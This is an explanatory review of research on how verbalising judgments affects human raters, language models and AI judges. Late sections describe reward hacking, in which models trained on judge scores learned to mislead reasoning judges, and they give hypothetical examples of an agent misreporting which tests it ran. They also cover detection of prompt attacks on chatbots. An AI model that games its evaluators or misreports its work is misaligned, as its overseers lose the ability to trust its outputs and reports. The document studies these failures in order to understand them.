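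Newell and Shanks point out that very few studies show that giving reasons makes choices objectively worse, rather than just less like other people's. One that does is Halberstadt and Levine (1999), which found that people who thought about reasons were worse at predicting the winners of college basketball games than people who went with their gut. In another 1999 experiment, described by Chin and Schooler, people judged how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs shared only surface details such as names and places, while others were analogous. People who listed reasons rated all the pairs as better matches and were worse at telling the two kinds apart. A reviewer with the same problem would be more lenient and worse at telling good work from bad.

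### Saying what you think without explaining it

Most of these experiments asked people to describe something or give reasons, which Ericsson and Simon expect to change how people think. People who think aloud speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves. To explain a thought to someone else, they have to turn it into a series of statements, decide how to refer to each thing, and check that the result makes sense. Doing this can help them solve a problem with several steps, which fits with what Fox and colleagues found, that explaining raises performance on average. When people describe a face or a taste, it may lead them to favour whatever is easy to put in a sentence.

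Fox and colleagues found that thinking aloud had a near-zero effect on average, even after they accounted for whether tasks were mainly visual. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), however, found that thinking aloud hurt performance on puzzles that call for a sudden insight, though not on analytic ones. Kim (2002) found that it hurt East Asian Americans' performance on reasoning problems but not European Americans', perhaps because the East Asian Americans relied more on seeing a problem as a whole.

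Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, ran what they believe is the largest experiment of this kind. They had 640 people think aloud while trying to make 24 out of four numbers using basic arithmetic. These people solved 49% of the problems, while a silent group given the same problems solved 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds per problem, but the same problems were hard for both groups. The silent group had only 60 people, so thinking aloud could still slightly reduce accuracy. Arithmetic is easy to put into words, so this result has little bearing on judgments of taste.

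For preferences, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people concentrated on their feelings without explaining them, which didn't disrupt their attitudes the way analysing reasons did. The equivalent in a rating task would be to ask raters how an answer came across, without asking why.

### Which oversight judgments are similar

None of these experiments involved AI output, so applying them to oversight is an inference. The most similar judgments in oversight are probably those of tone and style, such as whether a reply to a grieving user sounds sincere, or which of two short stories ends better. Reviewers may make these judgments well even if they can't say much about them. If they have to give reasons, they may turn to features that are easy to name, such as length or an extra fact, much as the women seem to have relied on whatever was easy to say about the posters.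 The choice between the two renewable-energy answers is a likely example.

Unlike impressions of faces or tastes, some judgments rest on facts that anyone can look up or test, such as whether a list uses the right letters, a sum is correct, or a cited court case exists. A reviewer can put these reasons into words without losing anything. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues make a similar point about can openers, which people like for a few obvious reasons.

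Putting impressions into words probably also harms some reviewers' judgment more than others'. If the wine results carry over, the most vulnerable reviewers have read thousands of AI answers and developed a feel for them, but have never learned words for the answers' faults. Newcomers would be at less risk because they have less of a feel to lose, and professional editors because they already know the words. Training raters to name specific faults of style might then protect their judgment, as teaching concepts seems to have done with mushrooms.

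A sense that something is off falls between matters of style and facts that anyone can check. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has fixed a bug, and a reviewer finds the report a little too smooth. The lineup experiments suggest that if reviewers must describe the problem before flagging a report, they will flag fewer reports, both bad and acceptable. But unlike with a face, the reviewer can often find what caused the impression, such as a test that the agent claims to have run but that is missing from the log. The written reason can then describe the missing test instead of the impression that prompted the search.

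## Tasks on which step-by-step reasoning lowers a model's accuracy

Language models can also become less accurate when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, searched the psychological literature for tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or explain. They adapted six of these tasks for language models and compared the models' immediate answers with those they gave after writing a chain of thought. Reasoning clearly hurt performance on three of the six. Each pair in the table gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

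| Model | Judging letter strings (% right) | Matching faces (% right) | Learning labels with exceptions (passes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 → 57.1 | – | – |
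| Random guessing | 50 | 20 | – |

These models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so their scores are not a guide to how current models perform. The reasons step-by-step reasoning lowered their accuracy may still apply.

### Letter strings from a hidden grammar

In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They can do this fairly well without being able to say how, so the task is a good example of tacit judgment. Fallshore and Schooler found in 1993 that people did worse when they had to put their thinking into words. Telling people to look for rules has also hurt performance, though Liu and colleagues note that not every study finds this.

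The test for models used 100 generated grammars. Each question gave 15 example strings and one new string, which was either valid or had one letter changed. Eight models answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with it. The smaller Llama models lost only about two percentage points, but their accuracy without reasoning was just 54% to 61%, already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

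GPT-4o's accuracy on 440 questions fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it was told to reason. The paper's most prominent figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the same questions, compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that always reasons before answering. Reasoning may not account for that whole gap, because the two models are different.

One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this can happen. The new string, DGBDQC, was valid. GPT-4o looked for patterns and wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, although nine of the fifteen had fewer. It then rejected DGBDQC for having only six. As with the women who wrote about posters, something easy to state seems to have replaced a better overall impression. But the seven-letter rule was also false, which the human studies don't explain. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the way language models read text, in chunks that often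 contain several letters, which makes them prone to errors about spelling and length.

Better instructions helped only a little. GPT-4o scored 68.4% when told to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, which suits this kind of grammar. When it wrote five lines of reasoning and voted for the best one, it scored 64.6% on questions where its immediate answers were 94.0% right. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, except for one so simple that GPT-4o made no mistakes with or without it.

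Because the results give only accuracy, it's unclear whether reasoning lowered the models' discrimination or only shifted their threshold for rejecting a string.

### Faces that stay in view

The face task adapts the robbery experiment, in which describing the robber made people worse at picking him out. Each of 500 problems showed a computer-generated face and five candidates who all fitted the same description of features such as age, hair and eye colour. All six models did worse with reasoning. Two versions of InternVL2 scored below chance even without reasoning, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person. The useful evidence comes from the other four models, shown in the table, whose accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points with reasoning.

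This loss probably has a different cause from verbal overshadowing, which it resembles. The models still had the original picture when they answered, so no memory could fade or compete with the description. Liu and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the candidates had different descriptions, so words should have been enough to identify the right person. GPT-4o's accuracy fell even further, from 61% to 32% on 100 problems. The loss should have shrunk if the cause were that language is too coarse to distinguish similar faces. The models may instead have written down wrong details and then relied on them.

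### A rule that is right eight times out of ten

The task with exceptions comes from *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013). In its main experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two made-up categories, Dax and Kez. They saw a description, guessed the category, and learned the answer. They then studied the vehicle for seven seconds while either explaining aloud why it might belong to its category or saying whatever they were thinking.

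Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could succeed by memorising ten colours. Each also had a feature suited to either a cold climate, such as heavy insulation, or a hot one. The climate pattern predicted the category perfectly for some participants, but was wrong about two of the ten vehicles for others. Everyone went through the list until they got all ten right in a single pass or had completed 15 passes.

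When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never got all ten vehicles right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it had none, the explainers learned slightly faster, although that difference could be due to chance. In later tests, they knew the climate features better and the colours worse than the other group did, whether or not the pattern had exceptions. Explaining had directed their attention towards features that many vehicles shared. Good explanations usually do this, and it probably accounts for much of the benefit students get from explaining.

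In a second experiment, 164 people had to learn which of ten individuals often donate to charity. Explaining increased errors only when the patterns of age and personality had exceptions. The comparison group in this experiment expected to explain later, so the expectation alone can't have caused the harm. The vehicle experiment compared explaining with thinking aloud, which separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of talking, the distinction that Ericsson and Simon drew. A computer error destroyed nearly all the voice recordings, so Williams and colleagues couldn't check what people had said.

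Liu and colleagues replaced the colours with licence plates and had the models reason before each guess instead of after each answer. They also kept every earlier guess and correct answer in the conversation, so from the second pass on, a model could find the right label for any vehicle by looking up its plate.

In one sample list of ten vehicles, most Class A vehicles suit cold climates and most Class B vehicles suit warm ones. The two exceptions are the vehicle with plate D56KLM, which drives in jungles but belongs to Class A, and F78QRS, which is heavily insulated but belongs to Class B. A model that matches plates to classes will get both right on the second pass. A model that reasons about climate will put the jungle vehicle in Class B and, even after being corrected, may do the same on the next pass because the rule still works for the other eight. GPT-4o was still averaging eight out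 of ten after 15 passes with step-by-step reasoning, but usually had all ten right by the second or third pass without it.

In a sample chain of thought about a different jungle vehicle, GPT-4o discussed the jungle, the automatic transmission, the cloth seats and the two doors, but never mentioned the license plate. Reasoning did help on the first pass, when the model had no earlier answers to look up and a general rule was the best it could use.

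The right instructions removed the problem. GPT-4o learned the whole list in 11 of 30 runs when the researchers told it to focus on the plate, and in 14 of 15 when they told it to check first whether it had already seen the same plate. With both instructions, it got everything right on the second pass in all 15 runs. The model could therefore reason its way to the correct labels, but it didn't look in the right place unprompted, and whoever writes such an instruction must already know which feature matters.

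An AI judge that works from a policy and a log of past corrections could fail in the same way. Suppose the policy forbids promising refunds in customer-service replies, but supervisors have approved such promises for a few recalled products. A judge that reasons from the policy each time may keep rejecting replies that the log shows to be acceptable. Telling it to look for the same product in the log before considering the policy would be like telling GPT-4o to check the plate.

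### Contradictions, cups and apartments

The other three human findings did not clearly hold for models. In an experiment by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), people judged whether two statements could both be true. One such pair would be "If it rains, then it is always the case that the street gets wet" and "It is raining, but it is not the case that the street is wet." People who first explained how both could be true were worse at noticing the contradiction. Someone might think of a covered street and forget that the first statement includes "always".

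Reasoning made some models much better at this task and others worse. On pairs from one standard dataset, GPT-4o rose from 51% to 94% and Llama 3.1 70B from 50% to 82%, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 66% to 59% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 69% to 64%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models benefit because they have read a great deal of formal logic, whereas the human participants had no training in it. The starting scores also matter, because GPT-4o and Llama began at the guessing rate and could hardly get worse, while Claude and Gemini began above it.

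The cup task comes from Schwartz and Black (1999). People see a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape, and estimate how full the second must be for both to start pouring at the same angle. They do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they think it through in words. The five models chose among four marked levels, and reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of them. The researchers suggest that models have no physical intuition for reasoning to disrupt, because they have never handled a glass. The test also could not rule out a moderate loss, because it had only 100 problems and the models got just 35% to 42% right without reasoning, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

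In Dijksterhuis's (2004) apartment study, people read 48 statements about four apartments, each for four seconds. Those who then did an unrelated task picked the best apartment more often than those who deliberated. Larger later studies have mostly failed to find any advantage of distraction, so a model that does better with reasoning may not differ from people.

The version of the task given to models had 80 statements per apartment, all of which the model could consult while it reasoned. In the hardest set of choices, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 50%, while GPT-4o's stayed about the same. In their chains of thought, the models mostly added up how much each feature mattered, which people can't do with statements they have partly forgotten. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped from 42% to 6%, but only because it often failed to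 give an answer after reasoning.

These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they had to make to adapt each task for models may have removed the effect. A model that had to choose an apartment from an incomplete memory of the statements might do worse with reasoning, as the people in the original study did.

### How unusual these losses are

Chain of thought is well regarded mainly because it helps with mathematics. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of reasoning and immediate answers from 110 papers. On average, reasoning raised scores by 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

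Tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Reasoning helped mostly with doing calculations, and models did even better when they wrote out the problem formally and a separate program solved it.

Liu and colleagues used 378 of these comparisons to test whether psychology had helped them find tasks on which reasoning is unusually harmful. They drew 50 comparisons at random, calculated the average effect of reasoning, and repeated this 100,000 times. None of the random samples had as large an average loss as their own 50 comparisons, and only 11 contained at least as many losses.

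That rules out chance selection from this pool, but the test is easy to pass. The pool includes mathematics datasets on which reasoning produced gains of up to 67 points, so almost any set of tasks without calculation would do worse by comparison. The 50 comparisons also come from only six tasks, and results for different models on the same task are not independent. Three of the largest losses occurred because Llama failed to name an apartment. A fairer test would leave mathematics out of the pool and treat each task as a single result.

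Reasoning made results worse in 17 of 18 comparisons on the tasks involving letter strings, faces and exceptions, but in only 13 of 32 on those involving contradictions, cups and apartments. Evidence that deliberation hurts people's performance on a task is therefore a reason to test a model on it with and without reasoning, but it isn't enough to predict the result.

### What newer reasoning models do

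Developers now train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Many have a setting that turns this thinking off, so researchers can compare the same model's accuracy with and without it. The 2026 studies below looked for losses similar to those Liu found, but did not repeat Liu's six tasks.

Thinking often makes little difference. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an office across the street. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Both improved most on questions about what somebody means or intends. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on everyday physics, and Claude lost 20 on questions that depend on exactly what a word applies to. However, each category has only five questions, so one question is worth 20 points.

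*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested operations on individual letters, which are closer to the grammar task. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without thinking on the tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes fell from 95.2% to 88.6% with thinking. DeepSeek-R1-32B did better on several tasks in its thinking mode, but this gain is hard to interpret because the model still reasoned in its "non-thinking" mode.

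*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks, either by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them. Ordinary models did better on LogiQA2. The paper attributes this to LogiQA2 being a pattern-matching task, but that label is questionable because the benchmark consists of logic exam questions.

Longer thinking appears to lower accuracy more when a model must work out what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stories in which one character has beliefs about another's beliefs, up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% right at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. On a second benchmark, based on conversations, models without reasoning beat their reasoning counterparts in every pairing. On a third, however, the reasoning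 models won every pairing.

Some of the apparent harm may come from a cap on reply length. Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the nested stories cluster in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that cap would fall, so many of those replies may have ended before the model reached an answer. This would help explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. It scored 56% with no thinking, so a moderate amount of reasoning did help.

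### Reading "some" as "possibly all"

Reasoning can also change how a model interprets what people write. Most listeners who hear "some students passed" conclude that not all did, although the sentence is strictly true even if everyone passed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made the strict reading of "some" or "or" more common in 30 of 40 open models. It did the same in GPT-5, which became about 20 points less likely to take "some" to mean "not all". Four open models and DeepSeek-V4 shifted the other way.

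The effect depended on how long the model thought. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B was 37 points more likely to choose the everyday reading of "some" after 128 tokens of thinking, but 22 points less likely after 1,024. It seems to have started with what a speaker would normally mean and later reasoned its way to the dictionary meaning.

Both readings are legitimate, so this isn't strictly a loss of accuracy, but it could matter in oversight. If an AI agent reports that it ran "some of the tests", a person will suspect that it skipped others, while a judge that has reasoned for too long may not infer this. But thinking doesn't harm interpretation in general. It made Qwen3-8B 17.5 points better at understanding indirect answers to questions and about 11 points better at figurative language, both of which require working out what a remark means in context.

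### Stereotypes and the limits of the human parallel

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) extends the grammar result to social bias. People may learn stereotypes the same way they learn an artificial grammar, by absorbing which things tend to occur together. If reasoning disrupts that kind of knowledge, it should make models less biased.

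In one study, models paired words with names, for example by attaching "Ben" or "Julia" to words about careers and families. A score of 1 meant that every pairing fitted the stereotype, and 0 meant no bias. Across 15 stereotypes, step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's models showed a similar gap, with 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for o3, though this compares two different models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed with reasoning.

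The researchers then tested words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral in meaning, but it usually appears near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness", and people associate it with them. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, which counts against the idea that reasoning generally disrupts patterns learned from text. Claude and o3 may instead have detected stereotypes while reasoning and avoided them, as they were trained to.

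### Passing the right answer and leaving it

A model can also reach the right answer and then switch to a wrong one as it continues reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. They cut each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. If the models had always stopped at their first correct answer, their accuracy would have been nearly 10 points higher on average.

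No real system could achieve that, because it would need the answer key to know when to stop. The figure also includes lucky guesses. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of ten steps would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. But luck probably isn't the main explanation, because lucky guesses are less likely on questions without options, and models abandoned a correct answer more often on those questions (24% of cases) than on multiple-choice ones (11%).

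Reasoning to the end was still usually better than not reasoning. It raised R1-VL's accuracy from 26% to 53% on a test of mathematics with diagrams, but only from 79.6% to 80.3% on a test about science diagrams. Common methods for ending the reasoning early shortened it by up to half but did not prevent models from abandoning correct answers. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 such cases and found mostly faulty logic and misread images, with few calculation errors. Misread images could also explain why reasoning made models less accurate at matching faces even when the faces had different descriptions.

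### When a written step helps the next one

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) theorize in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that reasoning works well on tasks where each step depends on only a little of the text before it. For example, someone solving an equation who has written "2x = 20" can ignore the earlier lines.

Researchers trained versions of a small model to solve equations. Those that wrote out the current equation after every operation were the most accurate. Those that only listed the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", did no better than a model that answered immediately. But writing out the equation each time also made a model more vulnerable to errors. When the researchers inserted random operations into its reasoning, it tended to carry any mistake in the written equation through to the end.

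The theory was not designed to explain the grammar task, but it fits what GPT-4o wrote about DGBDQC. GPT-4o noted which letters can appear in which position, but it could not finish the problem from those notes alone, because the verdict still depended on all fifteen examples. The only line that settled the verdict was the false statement that every string had seven letters.

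## AI judges that reason before scoring

Many of the answers that AI judges evaluate are easier to check one step at a time than a letter string like DGBDQC. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, describe a judge comparing two solutions to a mathematics problem that turned on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge chose the solution with the more detailed explanations, which contained a counting error. With reasoning, the same model first worked out the number itself:

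⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

The brackets mean rounding down. The first term counts the seven multiples of 7 up to 50. The second adds one because 49 is 7 × 7 and contributes two sevens. The more detailed solution had undercounted the sevens in 49, and the judge now rejected it.

The judge worked out the number and could then check both solutions against it, however convincing their explanations were. This method doesn't catch a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right number, so a careful judge also has to check each step. A chain of thought suits both tasks because they can be broken into small steps.

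Writing out its reasoning can also help a judge consider several criteria separately. For example, a reply to a customer might be accurate and polite but twice the requested length. A judge that writes a finding on each point can use all three when it picks a score, while an immediate score may mostly reflect whichever point stands out. These benefits depend on the judge reasoning correctly. A judge that works out its own answer to a problem and gets it wrong may reject a correct one.

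### The same model with reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small versions of the open model Qwen3 on RewardBench with thinking on and off. They showed each pair of answers in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not affect the score. Thinking raised each version's average accuracy across the benchmark's four categories by about 10 points. The table gives the results for the largest version, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

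| Type of comparison | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Right only with thinking | Right only without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 2.66% | 1.82% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 22.53% | 3.96% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 6.15% | 2.70% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 16.58% | 1.72% |

In mathematics and code, thinking corrected almost ten times as many verdicts as it made wrong. (The figures are slightly inconsistent, since accuracy rose by 19 points but the last two columns imply a gain of 15.) The HelpSteer2-Preference judge was trained to write justifications like the raters', and its accuracy fell most in these same subjects, but a model in thinking mode can redo the calculation instead of just describing the answers.

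The gain on hard chat was about as large, although these comparisons involve little calculation. Many pair an answer that follows the user's instructions with one that looks more appealing but ignores them. Reasoning gives the judge a chance to go back to the instructions. Choosing a poster is different because the first impression may be the best evidence available.

Reasoning did not help a model that was too weak to judge. The smallest version scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on hard chat and safety, with or without thinking. The benefit extends to other languages. On a sample of comparisons in 23 language versions, thinking raised the largest model's average from 75.6% to 84.5%, but again made no difference to ordinary chat.

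Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks with three sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the one with 4 billion, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the one with 8 billion. The largest gains were again in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers had thought reasoning might not transfer to judging at all, because models like these learn to reason by solving problems and get no special training as judges.

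However, this study's prompt for the judges without reasoning still asked for "a short explanation" before the verdict, while the prompt for the reasoning judges asked for an explanation of any length. The results therefore compare judges that wrote a little with judges that wrote a lot, and don't show how either would compare with a judge that gives only a verdict.

The two teams also give very different estimates of how much computation reasoning adds. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning used about six times as many tokens in the two larger models and 19 times as many in the smallest. Jayarao and colleagues found that it added 82% for their largest model, but they measured total computation, including reading the question and both answers. By that measure, reasoning was far more efficient than adding seven worked examples to the prompt, which took eight times as much computation as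 the plain prompt and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points.

### When reasoning adds nothing or does harm

Zhang and colleagues read individual verdicts and found that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, as in the problem about sevens, but adds nothing when the better answer is obvious. In one comparison, the first answer attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the second to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly with and without reasoning, but took longer with it. A judge that doesn't know what makes Mars red probably wouldn't find out by writing more, which may be why reasoning helps so little on knowledge questions.

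Reasoning does harm when it leads the judge to consider things that don't matter. In the researchers' example, a medical multiple-choice question, the better answer chose option D. The reasoning judge decided that the question was mainly about testing a patient's sense of vibration, concluded that the answer was option I, and marked the better answer down. One could also say the judge solved the problem itself and got it wrong, which is the risk of the method that worked so well for the sevens.

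The judge without reasoning got the medical question right, but partly because the better answer was more detailed. It had also mistakenly favoured the more detailed solution to the mathematics problem. Some of the verdicts that reasoning appears to change from right to wrong may therefore have been right by luck.

Written criteria helped AI judges more than free reasoning did on safety comparisons. Jayarao and colleagues gave judges a rubric that spelled out, for example, what a proper refusal contains and when refusing a harmless request is a mistake. The largest model got 95.3% of safety comparisons right with the rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. The mid-sized model scored 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with thinking. The researchers explain that safety verdicts depend on a specific policy, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it hasn't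 been told what the policy is.

The team wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so the rubrics may suit its test cases better than new ones. They also didn't help the smallest model, whose accuracy on safety fell from 47.8% to 44.0%.

### Explanations and consistency

Many judgments have no answer key, so *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested whether judges are consistent instead. It used 650 questions with six answers each. Judges compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge changes its preference when the order changes, at least one verdict must be wrong. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, contradicted itself on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones.

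These judges had to explain each verdict before giving it. When the researchers told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent on both sets. On the hard pairs, Qwen3-30B's consistency got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved. The researchers conclude that explaining is a necessary check when one answer is clearly better, but that on hard pairs the strongest models can stay consistent without it. DeepSeek-V3 is a doubtful example of a strong judge, though. When both models explained their verdicts, it contradicted itself on 47% of hard pairs, compared with 41% for Qwen3-30B, so its consistency may not have dropped because it was already lower.

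Another experiment suggests that explaining helps by keeping a judge's criteria consistent. A judge that explains each comparison from scratch can favor detail in one and brevity in the next. When judges instead wrote a list of criteria once for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, they contradicted themselves 16% less often. Having several copies of a model debate each verdict, however, made judgments less consistent in three of four tests.

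Jayarao and colleagues also found that reasoning made verdicts harder to sway. When another model padded the worse answer to make it longer, the judge's consistency was 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it. When the answers swapped places, thinking raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%. Thinking didn't always help, since on hard chat questions the judge became slightly less consistent when the prompt named the supposed source of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert.

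Consistency is a weaker standard than accuracy, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself but could still be wrong. Among the 13 judges, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this comparison is between models, so it doesn't establish that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

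### Detecting attacks on chatbots

Switching on reasoning lowered the score of every model tested in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), by Le, Goh and Tang of Singapore's government technology agency. The models judged whether messages to public-service chatbots were attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. The test set had 159 attacks and 770 harmless messages, some of which were blunt instructions that looked like attacks.

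However, these judges already reasoned in their visible output. Their instructions made them sort the message into a category, rate the possible harm, question their own draft verdict and then decide. This procedure did better than a prompt from OpenAI's Guardrails software that has the judge give a verdict directly, with or without an explanation. The two prompts differ in other ways, including the categories they define, so the intermediate steps may not account for all of the improvement. The result still suggests that a judge with a good checklist gains little from also thinking freely.

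It's less clear why thinking would make the verdicts worse. Le and colleagues suggest that thinking adds needless complexity when the instructions are already explicit. They allowed only a little thinking. They also note that their judges can give different verdicts on the same message from run to run, so some of the differences could be noise.

The F1 score they used also doesn't show what changed. It combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are attacks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had similar F1 scores, 0.87 and 0.85, but their recall and precision imply that GPT-5.1 caught 125 attacks and raised 3 false alarms, while Gemini caught 146 and raised 37. Thinking could have lowered a model's F1 by moving its threshold for flagging messages in either direction, without making it any worse at telling attacks from harmless messages. That distinction matters most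 to organisations that can tolerate very few false alarms.

### Judges that train other models

AI judges also produce scores used to train other models. The model in training writes several answers to a request, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of bad answer, the model can learn to produce it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

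Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning judges prevent it. They chose a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these, the direct judges, learned to give only the score, while the reasoning judges also learned from gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought. The researchers used these judges to train three other models, then had gpt-oss-120b score those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

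Every model trained with a direct judge earned nearly perfect scores from that judge, but its scores from the strong judge rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger direct judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from the strong judge kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

The trained models' answers cast doubt on this apparent success for reasoning. The researchers examined more than 100 outputs from one of the models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to consistently mislead the judge instead of answering well. The same outputs also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the popular benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama model beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. The researchers rewrote the strong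 judge's instructions several times to warn about the problem, but it still failed to detect it.

Models learned to exploit both kinds of judge. The strong judge was not fooled by the outputs that exploited the direct judges, but it was fooled by those that exploited the reasoning judges. The second failure may be worse for a developer, because a final check with the strong judge would have caught the first problem but approved the model that exploited the reasoning judges.

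The reasoning judges may have shared the strong judge's weaknesses because they had learned to imitate its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without the strong judge's chains of thought, and these led to the same reward hacking as direct judges did. Judges that had learned to write about 43 tokens of reasoning before scoring led to more reward hacking than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 led to the best results by the strong judge's standard.

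### Why the benchmark gave no warning

Before using the judges for training, the researchers measured how closely each agreed with the strong judge on 738 answers. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the strong judge | Result, according to the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
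| Direct, 14 billion, given written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, never saw the strong judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, learned from the strong judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

Anyone choosing a judge by agreement would have picked the direct judge with written criteria, but training against it led to reward hacking, while training against the judge with the lowest agreement in the table led to high scores. Written criteria had worked well for safety comparisons, but here they made the judge more accurate on the benchmark without making it safer to train against.

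A benchmark measures how often a judge is right about a fixed set of answers. The 738 answers came from ordinary models that had not been trained to score well with this judge. But a model trained on the judge's scores produces new answers at every step, and training reinforces the ones that score well, so it in effect searches for answers the judge wrongly rates highly.

Suppose a judge scores 99 out of 100 answers correctly but gives a 9 to one rare kind of worthless answer. That flaw lowers its benchmark score by only one point. During training, though, the model writes eight answers to each request, and eventually one of them is the worthless kind. It gets a 9 while the others get a 6, so the next update makes answers like it more common. After enough updates, nearly every answer is worthless and nearly every score is wrong, although the judge hasn't changed. The sudden rise after 700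 to 1,000 steps fits this account, since it suggests that the models took a while to find a kind of answer that scored well and then used it everywhere.

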